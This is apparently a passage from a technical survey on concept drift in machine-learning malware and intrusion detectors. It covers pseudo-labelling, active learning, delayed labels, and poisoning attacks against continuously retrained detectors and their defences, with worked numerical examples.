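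Alam and colleagues tuned ADAPT's thresholds for Android on labelled apps newer than the training data, so the thresholds already reflected some drift. For EMBER, they reused the settings from BODMAS, and the gains were at most 1.2 points. This is only weak evidence that tuning matters, because EMBER also had less drift to correct in their test.

Some damage from retraining is visible only at a fixed false positive rate. Suppose a batch has 1,000 benign files, of which 30 score above 0.5, 10 of them above 0.6. To flag 1% of benign files, the operator sets the threshold at 0.6. After retraining on its own mistakes, the detector scores all 30 files above 0.8. The threshold must now rise above 0.8, and the detector misses any malware that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag the same 30 benign files before and after retraining, and F1 would not change. Minnei and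 colleagues' measure therefore penalizes growing confidence in errors more than F1 does, and it better suits an operator who can handle only a limited number of false alarms.

Minnei and colleagues trained their detector on data from January 2017, so it faced an abrupt change at the start of 2018, when EMBER's malware became harder to classify. ADAPT's training data came from January 2018, after the change. Self-training copes badly with abrupt changes, so this one may have contributed to its failure in Minnei and colleagues' test. But MORPH went through the same change and recovered in the following months, so the change alone doesn't make self-training fail.

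A direct test would run one model on the same EMBER months, with and without permanent pseudo-labels, using both quotas and thresholds, and report both measures. Without such a test, it is safest to treat pseudo-labels as a temporary aid for detectors that have drifted badly and have a large stock of true labels to train on. The studies agree that labels from analysts, even for a small random sample, usually help more when they are available.

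### Can another model provide better labels?

Several methods take the labels from a second model or learn from the new data in another way.

*INSOMNIA* (Andresini, Loglisci and Appice, 2021) detects network attacks using co-training, in which two different models train each other. One is a neural network. The other assigns each network flow to the class whose average flow is closest. When the neural network has low confidence in its prediction for a flow, the second model supplies the pseudo-label, and both then train on it. This can correct an error if the models misclassify different flows, but not if both classify an attack as benign.

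For malware, Alam and colleagues found the second model ineffective and replaced it with XGBoost. The adapted version reached an F1 of 49.8 on Drebin, better than either model without updates. On APIGraph it held up for two years and then declined sharply. On EMBER it scored 87.1, below the 92.3 of an unchanged XGBoost model, so pairing a strong model with a weaker one can also lower performance.

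Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, use an autoencoder, a neural network whose encoder compresses a flow and whose decoder reconstructs it. Each part produces a label for the flow, and they choose between the two. To get each label, they score how similar the flow's representation in that part is to that of the average normal flow. They fit one bell curve to the scores of normal training flows and another to those of attacks, and a new flow gets the label of the curve that fits its score better.

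If the encoder and decoder disagree, the part that separated the classes better in training decides. The measure of separation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For bell curves with means μₐ and μₙ and standard deviations σₐ and σₙ (a for attacks, n for normal traffic), it is

KL = ln(σₙ/σₐ) + (σₐ² + (μₐ − μₙ)²)/(2σₙ²) − ½.

Suppose the encoder's scores have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for normal flows, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for attacks. The divergence between the two distributions is 18.8. If the decoder's means are 0.9 and 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, its divergence is only 2.0, so the method uses the encoder's label for every flow. An earlier method made this choice separately for each flow. Deciding once for the whole distribution is less sensitive to unusual flows, but the choice may be wrong if drift affects the encoder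 more than the decoder.

The system achieved F1 scores up to 11.7% higher than those of OWAD, an earlier method that adapts with manual labels. But one of its two tests is weak evidence. In that test, the system trained on simulated traffic from 2017 and was tested on traffic from 2019. The 2019 traffic had too few normal flows, so Mousavipour and colleagues generated more by interpolating between real ones, until 98% of the normal flows were synthetic. The features also included encoded timestamps and addresses, which can reveal when and where researchers staged an attack. The other test, on a decade of traffic from Kyoto University, is more realistic.

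LFreeDA, by Li and Bertino, lets the unlabelled files take part in training the model that labels them. It works in three steps:

1. It turns each Windows program into a small grey image of its bytes. A neural network learns to classify the old, labelled images while making old and new images hard to tell apart in its internal representation. It must also be able to reconstruct the images, so that it doesn't discard information that matters for the new ones.
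2. The network labels the new files. LFreeDA keeps a label only if the confidence is at least 95% and the file is not an outlier among the files with the same label.
3. A second model trains on the old true labels and the selected new ones. It uses each program's control-flow graph, a map of the order in which its instructions can run.

Li and Bertino tested it on malware from 2024, with 27% to 50% new families each month. The two filters kept 61% of the files and raised label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2%. The final detector averaged 82% accuracy and an F1 of 79. These scores were 9 to 11 points higher than without adaptation and at most 3.4 points lower than with true labels for all new files. The detector's accuracy matched that of an earlier method with 300 true labels. Each month's labelling model starts again from the true labels, so errors can't pass from one month to the next as they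 can in ADAPT.

The benign files had no dates and came from clean Windows installations, so the experiment assumed that benign software doesn't drift. The method also needs plenty of new data. In a test on seven malware families, labelling worked much better for classes with at least 244 new samples. Several families had fewer than 60, as new malware families often do at first. Overall accuracy was only 52.9%, lower than the earlier method achieved with ten true labels per class.

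*MADCAT* (Roh, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) adapts an Android malware detector to new apps, using pseudo-labels only to select equal numbers of apps from the two classes, not as training targets. The detector learns to fill in randomly hidden features, which requires no labels. Continuing this training on the new apps updates its internal representation, while the part that classifies apps as malicious or benign stays fixed. A wrong pseudo-label therefore affects which apps the detector trains on, but does not train it to classify malware as benign.

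On apps from 2015 to 2018, Roh and colleagues' method had a higher F1 than an unchanged model. The main experiment used true labels to balance the classes, but using pseudo-labels instead gave only slightly worse results. However, the improvement came mostly from classifying benign apps more accurately. Accuracy on malware was about the same as without adaptation and sometimes slightly lower, so the method reduced false alarms but not missed malware.

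## Which samples should analysts label, and what happens while labels are late?

Analysts' labels usually help a drifting detector more than its own predictions do, but they are scarce. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury et al., 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 new apps a day can check fewer than one in a hundred. Active learning means choosing those few deliberately. *Trident* (2026) describes it as the predominant technique against drift in malware detection, and as effective but costly.

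The simplest method is uncertainty sampling, which sends analysts the samples that the detector finds hardest to classify. For a detector with score f(x), the uncertainty is

U(x) = 1 − max(f(x), 1 − f(x)).

An app with a score of 0.55 has an uncertainty of 0.45, and one with a score of 0.02 has an uncertainty of 0.02. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *CADE* that the score only compares how well a sample fits the known classes. The detector can therefore assign a new kind of malware to one of these classes with high confidence, even if it fits none of them. Several methods address this by trying to measure how unfamiliar a sample is.

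### Conformal evaluation

Transcend, a system by Jordaney and colleagues, and its successor Transcendent, by Barbero and colleagues, compare each new sample with earlier samples of the class that the detector assigned it to. They use a nonconformity score α, which is higher the less a sample resembles that class. If S contains the scores of the earlier samples, called calibration samples, the p-value of a new sample z is

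p(z) = (number of scores in S that are at least α(z)) / (number of scores in S).

Suppose a linear detector classifies an app as malicious, and nonconformity means closeness to the decision boundary. Ten malicious calibration apps lie 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 from the boundary. If the new app lies 0.6 from it, two of the ten are at least as close, so p = 0.2. Each class has its own threshold. If the threshold for malware is 0.25, the system rejects the detector's verdict and sends the app to an analyst. An app at a distance of 1.5 has p = 0.5, so the system accepts the detector's verdict.

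A sample's credibility is the p-value for its predicted class, and its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. An app with p-values of 0.03 for malicious and 0.02 for benign resembles neither class, so its credibility is only 0.03, even though its confidence is 0.98.

The original Transcend had to retrain the detector once for every training sample, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the data that Barbero and colleagues used. One of their faster versions sets aside part of the training data for calibration and took 11.5 hours. Another took about 36 hours. It divides the data into ten parts, uses each in turn for calibration, and takes a vote of the ten resulting models on whether to accept a verdict.

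They trained Drebin on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, the average F1 over time (AUT) was 0.44 to 0.48, depending on the version. For apps whose verdicts the system accepted, AUT was 0.76 with the single calibration set and 0.95 with the vote. Analysts would have received about 26 apps a day, well within their estimated capacity. The original test of Transcend combined two separately collected datasets, which made the drift unnaturally large and easy to detect.

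The higher scores exclude the rejected apps, many of which were hard to classify. With the single calibration set, F1 on the rejected apps was zero in every month, which means the detector would have missed every malicious app among them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the detector would have misclassified all the rejected apps, but F1 doesn't count benign apps that are correctly passed, so the detector may have classified some of the benign ones correctly.

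The p-value can also fail to flag malware that the detector confidently misclassifies. If nonconformity means closeness to the decision boundary, p-values rank the apps within a predicted class exactly as the detector's score does, so a malicious app far inside the benign region gets high credibility. This may explain why an earlier study of Windows malware, cited in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), found that selection by nonconformity performed about as well as uncertainty sampling.

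### Distance from known classes

CADE, the system by Yang and colleagues, learns its own measure of similarity. A neural network compresses each sample into a short vector, and training moves samples of the same class together and samples of different classes apart. This is contrastive learning. For two samples whose vectors are a distance d apart, the contrastive loss is

- d² if they belong to the same class
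- max(0, m − d)² if they belong to different classes, where m is the separation that training aims for.

A second loss term requires the network to reconstruct the original features from the vector, so that it keeps information about them.

CADE then measures the distance from a new sample to the centre of each class. Some classes are more spread out than others, so it divides by the typical spread:

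A = |d − median distance in the class| / MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the distances, multiplied by a constant. If the training samples of a class lie 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 from its centre, the median is 1.3 and the median deviation from it is 0.2. With the usual constant of 1.48, MAD is about 0.3. A new sample at a distance of 3.0 has A = 5.7, above CADE's limit of 3.5, while one at 2.2 has A = 3.0. A sample above the limit for every class counts as drifting, and analysts start with the samples farthest from their nearest centre.

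Yang and colleagues tested CADE by leaving one class out of training and checking whether it could detect that class later. On eight families of Android malware, CADE's F1 averaged 0.96 and Transcend's 0.80. On network traffic with three types of attack, the scores were 0.96 and 0.65. Some of CADE's false alarms on the Android data were unusual variants of known families, which an analyst might want to see anyway.

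The Android test contained no benign apps, which cause trouble in practice. When Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a network of this kind on benign apps and two malware families, it placed about half the samples of a third family inside or near the benign region. When they used CADE's score to choose 200 apps a month to label for a linear detector, the average F1 was 0.845, compared with 0.885 for uncertainty sampling. A method can therefore recognise new malware families well among other malware and still choose poor samples for a detector that mostly processes benign apps.

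### Changes in normal behaviour

Some network detectors learn only from normal traffic and flag whatever looks different. Such a detector becomes outdated when new software or devices change what is normal, but not when new attacks appear. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, designed OWAD to handle changes in normal traffic. It looks for a small set of samples that represents the change as a whole.

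OWAD first converts each raw score into a rank, the share of known normal samples that look less normal. It then compares the distribution of these ranks in old and new data, using a permutation test like the one for MMD. If they differ, it chooses old samples to keep and new samples to label by minimizing

L = L(accuracy) + λ₁ · L(labelling) + λ₂ · L(certainty).

The first term measures how much the distribution of the chosen samples differs from the new distribution. The second penalizes dropping old samples and adding new ones, since only the new ones need labels. The third pushes the method towards a clear yes or no for each sample.

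Suppose 100 old flows are split evenly between score ranges A and B. In the new traffic, 40% of flows fall in A, 40% in B and 20% in a new range C. Keeping all the old flows and adding 25 new ones from C reproduces these proportions, so analysts have to check only those 25. They remove any attacks, and the detector trains on the rest.

On supercomputer logs, with labels for at most 30% of the new samples, one OWAD update reduced false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. Retraining on the most uncertain samples left 2,238 false alarms and raised missed anomalies to 233. Han and colleagues argue that uncertain samples show only what is happening near the detection threshold, while normal behaviour may have changed elsewhere.

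OWAD was also tested on logs from a Chinese power grid. In week 9 it found a shift on two of three devices and updated their detectors. In week 18 the updated detectors raised 154 and 98 false alarms, whereas the old ones would have raised 1,678 and 3,103. However, OWAD compares only the detectors' scores, so it can't find a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same.

### Learning which apps are similar

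Chen, Ding and Wagner's 2023 active learning method for Android malware changes both the detector and how it chooses samples to label. Its network has an encoder that turns each app into a vector and a classifier that uses the vector to decide whether the app is malicious.

CADE's training treats two malware families as just as different from each other as from benign apps. The hierarchical contrastive loss of Chen, Ding and Wagner distinguishes three kinds of pairs. For a pair at distance d, with a margin m, the penalty is

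- max(0, d − m) if both apps are benign, or if they are malware from different families
- d if they are malware from the same family
- max(0, 2m − d) if one is malicious and the other benign.

The loss for an app is the sum of the average penalties for each kind of pair. With m = 1 and a distance of 0.8 between two apps, the penalty is 0 if they are malicious and from different families, 0.8 if they are from the same family, and 1.2 if one is malicious and the other benign. All malware should therefore form one large cluster with a smaller cluster for each family, and a new family is more likely to land near other malware. The total training loss is L = L(contrastive) + λ · L(classification), where the second term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions.

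To find uncertain apps, the method calculates a pseudo-loss, which is what this loss would be if the detector's prediction were right. The calculation uses the new app's predicted label and the true labels of the nearest labelled apps in the training data. It leaves out the family term because the detector doesn't predict a family.

Suppose the detector classifies an app as benign, its benign neighbours lie 0.4 and 0.6 away, and its malicious neighbours lie 0.5 and 0.7 away. With m = 1, the benign neighbours add nothing to the contrastive part because they are within a distance of 1. The malicious neighbours should be at least 2 away, so they fall short by 1.5 and 1.3 and add the average, 1.4. This high value puts the app near the top of the analysts' list. If all its neighbours were benign and within a distance of 1, the contrastive part would be zero.

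Each month, the detector classifies the new apps, analysts label those with the highest pseudo-loss, and the detector trains further on the enlarged data. The next month's apps serve as the test. Chen, Ding and Wagner used one dataset from 2012 to 2018 and another from 2019 to 2021, both with about 10% malware. They trained on the first year, tuned the settings on the next six months, and tested on the rest. Each cell below compares a linear detector with uncertainty sampling (first) and the new method (second):

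| Labels per month | F1, older apps | Malware missed, older apps | F1, newer apps | Malware missed, newer apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.877 / 0.892 | 16.9% / 15.2% | 0.634 / 0.799 | 48.8% / 27.7% |
| 100 | 0.884 / 0.904 | 15.4% / 13.7% | 0.683 / 0.801 | 43.1% / 27.4% |
| 200 | 0.885 / 0.927 | 14.1% / 9.4% | 0.702 / 0.805 | 40.3% / 27.7% |
| 400 | 0.890 / 0.935 | 12.9% / 7.8% | 0.741 / 0.858 | 34.7% / 21.5% |

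The widely cited eightfold reduction in labelling comes from the older apps. The new method reached an F1 of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method, a neural network with uncertainty sampling, needed 400. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the target F1 and the method used for comparison. The linear detector's F1 rose by only 0.013 with eight times as many labels, so a small difference in F1 can correspond to a large difference in labels. Chen, Ding and Wagner also improved several older methods, and their version of CADE reached 0.89 with 200 labels, which reduces the saving to fourfold. The new method's advantage was greater on the newer apps, where it did better with 50 labels than any earlier method did with 400.

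Most of the improvement came from the new detector rather than the choice of apps to label. With uncertainty sampling and 200 labels a month on the older apps, replacing the linear detector with the new one raised F1 from 0.885 to 0.915. Replacing uncertainty sampling with the pseudo-loss then raised it to 0.927.

### Getting more from each label

A few new labels can have little effect when the training data contain tens of thousands of old ones. Chen, Ding and Wagner recommend a warm start (fine-tuning the current model) over a cold start (retraining from scratch). New samples tend to have larger losses than old ones, so they have more influence when training continues. But results were mixed for the improved version of CADE. With 400 labels a month on the newer apps, its F1 was 0.779 with a cold start and 0.680 with a warm start.

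Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, found that neither works best when new labels are scarce. Their method represents each program by its control-flow graph and trains three networks:

1. A generator turns the graph into a vector.
2. A discriminator tries to tell from the vector whether the program comes from before or after the drift.
3. A classifier predicts the program's label from the same vector.

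The discriminator minimizes its error, while the generator and classifier together minimize γ · L(g) + L(c). L(g) is low when the discriminator can't tell old samples from new ones, and L(c) is the classification error on old samples plus λ times the error on the few new labelled ones. The generator therefore learns features that look the same before and after the drift but still identify malware, so the classifier can't rely on features that have disappeared from newer programs.

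On malware from 2024, the method with 200 labels a month was as accurate as training with 1,002 to 1,209 labels a month, which covered 75% of the new samples. A warm start needed 500 labels. In a separate test on identifying malware families, ten samples of each new family were enough to improve on the other methods by 9 to 14%.

Li and colleagues also found that a common test exaggerates how well detectors adapt to drift. Researchers often leave one malware family out of training and treat it as drifted malware. In Big-15, a Microsoft dataset, different families had very similar control-flow graphs, so a detector could recognise the "new" family without adapting. Li and colleagues regrouped the programs into distinct clusters, and their method lost only 0.5% accuracy on average, less than the alternatives.

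A more recent system, FARM, by Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), also works from a few labels. It groups unfamiliar Windows programs into clusters and classifies them by comparing them with a typical example of each class. It retrains fully only after enough drifted samples have accumulated.

### Finding confident errors

Uncertainty sampling can't correct mistakes that a detector makes with high confidence. Suppose 200 of 10,000 new apps belong to a new malware family and the detector gives them all a score of 0.02. If at least 100 other apps have scores closer to 0.5, analysts who label the 100 most uncertain apps will see none of the family. The next model will probably miss the family too, so analysts still won't label any of its apps.

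This happened in the experiments by Chen, Ding and Wagner. In June 2014, both the linear detector and the new one missed every sample of Mecor, a ransomware family that accounted for 47% of all missed malware that month. The pseudo-loss selected some Mecor apps for labelling, and the new detector's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling never selected any, and the linear detector's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. But the pseudo-loss has a similar limit, because it is low for a malicious app that is surrounded by benign ones and that the detector confidently calls benign.

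Random selection doesn't depend on the detector's output. In the example with 200 missed apps, 100 random checks would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the family had only 20 apps, the chance would be 18%, so random checks take longer to find small families that the detector misses. Random checks also let the operator estimate the miss rate, whereas a sample chosen for uncertainty would first need a correction for how it was chosen.

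The most uncertain apps may be dozens of near-identical copies, and labelling them all improves the detector little more than labelling one. Diversity methods try to avoid this. CoreSet, for example, repeatedly picks the sample farthest from everything chosen so far. This can reveal a new family whatever score the detector gives it, but it also wastes labels on odd files that resemble nothing else.

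BADGE combines diversity with uncertainty. For each sample, it computes how training on the detector's own prediction would change the detector, then chooses samples whose changes differ, which works well for avoiding duplicates. For a linear detector that calls a sample benign, this change is proportional to f(x) · x, the sample's score times its feature vector. An app with a score of 0.02 has a change vector 1/25 as long as that of an app with the same features and a score of 0.5, so BADGE rarely picks it, even if the detector is wrong.

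In the comparison by Minnei and colleagues, random selection beat pure uncertainty sampling on the Windows data by 0.08 to 0.10 in F1 when the labelling budget was 1% or 2%, but it fell behind at 10%. An operator could therefore use most of the budget for uncertain or unfamiliar samples, limit near-duplicates, and reserve a fixed share for random checks of samples the detector classified as benign.

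### When labels arrive late

Most of these experiments supply the label as soon as the method asks for it. In practice, a file may wait in a sandbox queue and then for an analyst. Drift lengthens the wait because it makes more samples look suspicious. Suppose analysts can label 80 samples a day and usually receive 26. If a new wave of malware increases the number they receive to 120 a day for 30 days, they will have a backlog of 1,200 samples, or 15 days of work.

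Antivirus verdicts arrive faster but can change. *SEED* (2026) cites studies in which labels from services such as VirusTotal took weeks to several months to settle. It therefore waits one, three or eleven months before adding samples to the store of old data that it uses for retraining. One month is enough to catch early corrections, and the longer waits give labels more time to settle. This delay means that the stored examples of new malware are months old when the detector first trains on them.

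*DT-GOL* (2026) calls the period between the start of drift and the arrival of the first labels for post-drift samples the "blind adaptation zone". In its example, drift starts at sample 5,000 and labels arrive 500 samples late, so every label that arrives before sample 5,500 describes pre-drift data. This delays error-based alarms, and a detector that learns from each label keeps adapting to the old conditions.

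In the OWAD study, a late update led to worse detection on supercomputer logs. When Han and colleagues updated the detector at the first of several checkpoints, its F1 at the third was about 0.65. When they waited until the second checkpoint, F1 at the third was below 0.45, even though the training data were more recent. They suggest that recovery becomes harder as the shift grows. The experiment delayed a whole update rather than individual labels, and the result comes from a single dataset.

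How useful a late label is depends on how long the attack lasts. Labels that take 30 days can help for up to 90 days of a 120-day campaign, but they arrive too late for a 20-day campaign unless it returns. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) studies this relationship between delay and drift, building on a method that reclassifies samples while they wait for their labels. Labels for other samples improve the detector in the meantime, so it may detect an attack it first missed. The operator can then remove the malicious file, but only after it has entered the system.

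### Can software do the labelling?

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe three recent systems for network traffic that try to cope with scarce or late labels. NOCTOWL gradually adjusts a readable decision tree using labels that arrive late and cover only a sample of the traffic. SPIDER combines a small number of labels with unlabelled data and keeps little old data in memory. CARAVAN uses software called labelling agents to produce the labels, and uses an estimate of accuracy to decide when to retrain.

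Automatic labels remove most of the delay, but as in co-training, the agent can correct the detector only where it doesn't make the same errors. Suppose a detector misses 100 attacks and the agent misses 20% of all attacks. If their errors are independent, the agent corrects about 80 of the 100. If both rely on the same features, the agent might also miss 90 of them and correct only 10. In the earlier model of the miss rate, true labels had to correct more than 23% of the misses to keep errors from growing, so correcting 10% would not be enough, even though the agent catches 80% of all attacks.

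An accuracy estimate based on the agent's labels has the same weakness. When the detector and the agent both label an attack benign, the estimate counts the detector's prediction as correct. Analysts who review only the disagreements will never find these errors, so they would also have to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

Many malware experiments use software instead of human analysts to label samples. Chen, Ding and Wagner took their labels from later VirusTotal results, which they assumed had become correct over time. For the newer apps, they counted an app as malicious only if more than 15 antivirus products flagged it and as benign only if none did. This excluded the ambiguous apps that a real analyst would find hardest. Malware that every product still missed counted as benign in both the training and the test data, so a detector that learned to ignore it would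 not have scored lower.

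## Can an attacker steer a detector that keeps learning?

An attacker can deliberately poison a detector by supplying samples meant to influence what it learns, unlike self-poisoning, in which the detector trains on its own mistakes. A network detector that learns from live traffic is vulnerable because anyone who can send traffic to the network can add to the detector's training data. Malware detectors have a similar weakness, since operators often collect training files from public platforms that accept uploads from anyone.

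Correct labels are the main remedy for self-poisoning, but they don't rule out deliberate poisoning. An attacker can submit harmless samples that analysts label correctly but that still shift what the detector classifies as normal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes attackers who want a later attack to pass as normal from those who want to cause so many errors that the detector becomes unusable. Regular retraining can make either problem worse, because small shifts can add up over many rounds.

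### A detector with a centre and a radius

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker could move a simple network detector. The detector describes normal traffic by a centre c, the average of past samples, and a fixed radius r. It flags a sample x if the distance ‖x − c‖ is greater than r. If it accepts the sample, it updates the centre:

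c(new) = c + (x − c)/n,

where n is the window size, which determines how much weight each new sample gets. The detector starts with clean data and never learns from samples that it flags. An accepted sample lies at most r from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most r/n.

If every new sample came from the attacker, i samples could move the centre of a detector with a fixed window by up to i/n radii. If the detector never discards old data, each new sample has less weight than the one before, and the limit falls to ln(1 + i/n) radii. With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii would take at least 3,000 samples with a fixed window and about 19,100 with unlimited memory.

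Unlimited memory gives much less protection against attacks that already resemble normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 known web exploits against a detector trained on requests to a research institute's web server. The exploits lay just 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the normal region. Even for the farthest one, unlimited memory would raise the minimum number of samples an attacker needs only from 179 to 196.

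### What a cap on the attacker's share achieves

Normal traffic limits the attack by pulling the centre back. Suppose that each training sample comes from the attacker with probability ν, and that the normal samples are still centred on the original position. If D is the average shift so far, in radii, the worst-case change per sample is

(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n.

The attacker's samples contribute the first term and normal samples the second. The two balance when D = ν/(1 − ν), so the average shift can't exceed this value however long the attack lasts. With a large window, the actual shift stays close to the average. The table applies the formula to the 20 exploits:

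| Attacker's share of training data | Largest average shift, in radii | Exploits within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0 of 20 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0 of 20 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 5 of 20 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 20 of 20 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 20 of 20 |

To hide an exploit at distance d, the attacker needs a share of at least d/(1 + d), which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% for these exploits. Simulations agreed closely with the formula. For the farthest exploit, the attack failed with a share of 14% and succeeded with 16%. For the nearest, it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

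The bound assumes that the detector accepts all normal samples. In practice, a shift can push some of them outside the radius, and they then stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring false alarms. If the share of normal samples that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier state. The bound becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

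In the experiments, a limit of 0.5% was high enough not to disrupt normal operation. If the attacker's share is 5%, this limit raises the largest average shift from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, which is about the distance to the nearest exploit. Capping the attacker's share at 5% therefore leaves almost no safety margin.

The cap must apply to the training data, since an attacker's share of traffic can vary. An outside attacker who sends 50 flows an hour accounts for 5% of the total when there are 950 normal flows, but 33% at night when there are only 100. An operator can keep the attacker's share down by limiting how many training samples come from each source, but the detector then learns less from legitimate sources that send a lot of traffic.

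### Gradual poisoning and robust statistics

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector for sudden surges of traffic in a backbone network, such as those in denial-of-service attacks. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic on the network's links varies most. It treats variation in these directions as normal and raises an alarm if the remaining variation is too large. An attacker can add traffic that distorts these directions so that a later attack looks normal.

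In a test on traffic from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks before poisoning. After one week of training on poisoned data, in which average traffic on the affected links was 10% higher, it missed 28%.

Poisoning spread over several weeks needed smaller changes. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything it had flagged. When the attacker's additions raised average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks. At growth rates of 5% or less, this filter removed only about 5% of the added traffic, because each model had itself been trained on data that contained some poison.

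Their defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces the statistics that a few extreme values can distort. Ordinary PCA finds directions with a large standard deviation, which depends on squared distances from the mean. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which CADE also uses. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the MAD is 1.5. If the last value changes from 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 40, but the MAD stays the same. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold with the median and the MAD.

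In the one-week experiments, ANTIDOTE roughly halved the share of attacks missed at each level of poisoning. It performed almost as well as ordinary PCA without poisoning, and was already better overall when poisoning raised average traffic by 5%. At increases above 20%, ordinary PCA was close to random guessing.

These results may overstate how well ANTIDOTE protects against an attacker who knows about it. The strongest poisoning method in the experiments was designed for ordinary PCA, and it had the least effect on ANTIDOTE. An attack designed for ANTIDOTE might do more damage.

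Robust statistics can also ignore real changes. If a new backup service is active in 10% of the measurements, its traffic may look like outliers. The detector would then keep raising false alarms about it until the service became more common or an operator intervened.

### Are drift detectors exposed too?

Many malware systems pair their classifier with a second model that finds unfamiliar samples for analysts to label. Malware then has to get past both models to go unnoticed. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this combination with CADE and Transcendent, the two drift detectors from the previous section, on one Windows and one Android dataset.

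Heavier manipulation usually works better against a malware classifier alone, but it could make the attack less successful against a classifier combined with a drift detector, because the samples looked unfamiliar and were more likely to be sent to an analyst. Adding more poisoned training data could also make the attack less successful. The drift detectors CADE and Transcendent sometimes gave different results for the same sample, because a sample can be far from the centre of the benign class without being close to the boundary between the classes.

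A drift detector can therefore make manipulation harder, but an attacker can also influence the detector itself. The experiments assumed that analysts checked the 500 most unfamiliar samples each month, which was 8% of about 6,200 Windows files or 12% of about 4,100 Android apps. That is far more than many companies could check. If analysts checked fewer, more manipulated samples would escape review.

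### Other defences and their costs

*Limits on change per update* slow an attack and give the operator time to notice it. If the centre can move by at most 0.01 radii a day, an attacker needs at least 18 days to reach the farthest of the 20 exploits. But the detector also needs at least 50 days to follow a genuine shift of half a radius. A daily limit doesn't restrict how far the centre can move in total, so the operator also needs a limit on the distance from the last trusted model. When the detector reaches that second limit, a person has to decide whether to allow further change.

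*Trusted reference data* are samples that the operator has checked and that outsiders can't alter. Mascherari Press' *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a test called Reject on Negative Impact. The operator trains one model with a new sample and one without it, then compares their accuracy on data with known labels. The operator discards the sample if it makes the model significantly less accurate.

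Testing 10,000 new samples separately would require 10,000 extra models, so batches are more practical. A single poisoned sample may also have too small an effect to measure. With 1,000 reference samples, the smallest possible change in accuracy is 0.1 percentage points, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The reference data must also stay current. If new malware resembles old benign apps, learning to detect it may lower accuracy on an old reference set even though the update is useful.

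Clean reference data can also help an operator decide how many outliers to remove before training. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* recommends assuming that some of the training data is contaminated, typically 1% to 5%, and adjusting that figure using data known to be clean. If an operator removes the most unusual 3% of 100,000 flows, and only 200 of the 100,000 are malicious, then at least 2,800 of the 3,000 discarded flows are harmless. These may include the first examples of new legitimate behaviour.

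*Source diversity* prevents one contributor from controlling an update. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* considers a system in which a server merges models trained locally by many clients. The server can reject suspicious models or trim extreme contributions. Suppose five sites propose shifts of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.096, but it falls to 0.023 if the server drops the highest and lowest values. But if the site that proposed 0.40 was the first to see a real change, the others won't learn from it. The method also fails if one attacker controls several of the supposedly independent sources.

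*Delayed admission* keeps new samples out of training until more evidence is available. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing them, for example for 24 hours, until the operator can estimate the false alarm rate reliably. Longer delays also leave time for antivirus verdicts to change. In the retraining example from the second section, each extra day of delay adds 1 to a total daily cost of 30, so holding samples for 30 days would double it. An operator could admit samples from trusted sources sooner and hold back the rest.

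*Rollback* restores an earlier model after an operator discovers poisoning. It is quick if the operator has kept old versions, but it removes anything useful the detector has learned since the restored version. The operator has to know when the poisoning began, or the restored model may also be poisoned. An operator who has recorded which samples went into each update can remove the bad ones and retrain on the rest. If the bad samples stay in the training data, the detector could learn from them again at the next update.

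### Telling manipulation from real drift

Real drift and poisoning both change the data, and a detector that has only those data may not be able to distinguish drift from poisoning. Abilene's traffic changed so much from week to week that ordinary PCA often worked poorly even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore tested gradual poisoning on synthetic traffic without long-term drift. Gradual poisoning would be harder to recognise in a real network, where the traffic also drifts.

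Slowing a centre-and-radius detector's learning isn't enough, because it limits an attacker's influence but also delays adaptation to genuine change. If an attacker supplies 5% of the training data, they can move the centre by an average of 0.032 radii after 1,000 samples with a window of 1,000, but by only 0.005 radii with a window of 10,000. Without an attacker, the detector completes 63% of a genuine shift over the same number of samples with the smaller window, but only 10% with the larger one. These adaptation figures assume that the detector accepts the new normal samples. If the shift is so large that they all fall outside the radius, the detector never learns from them.

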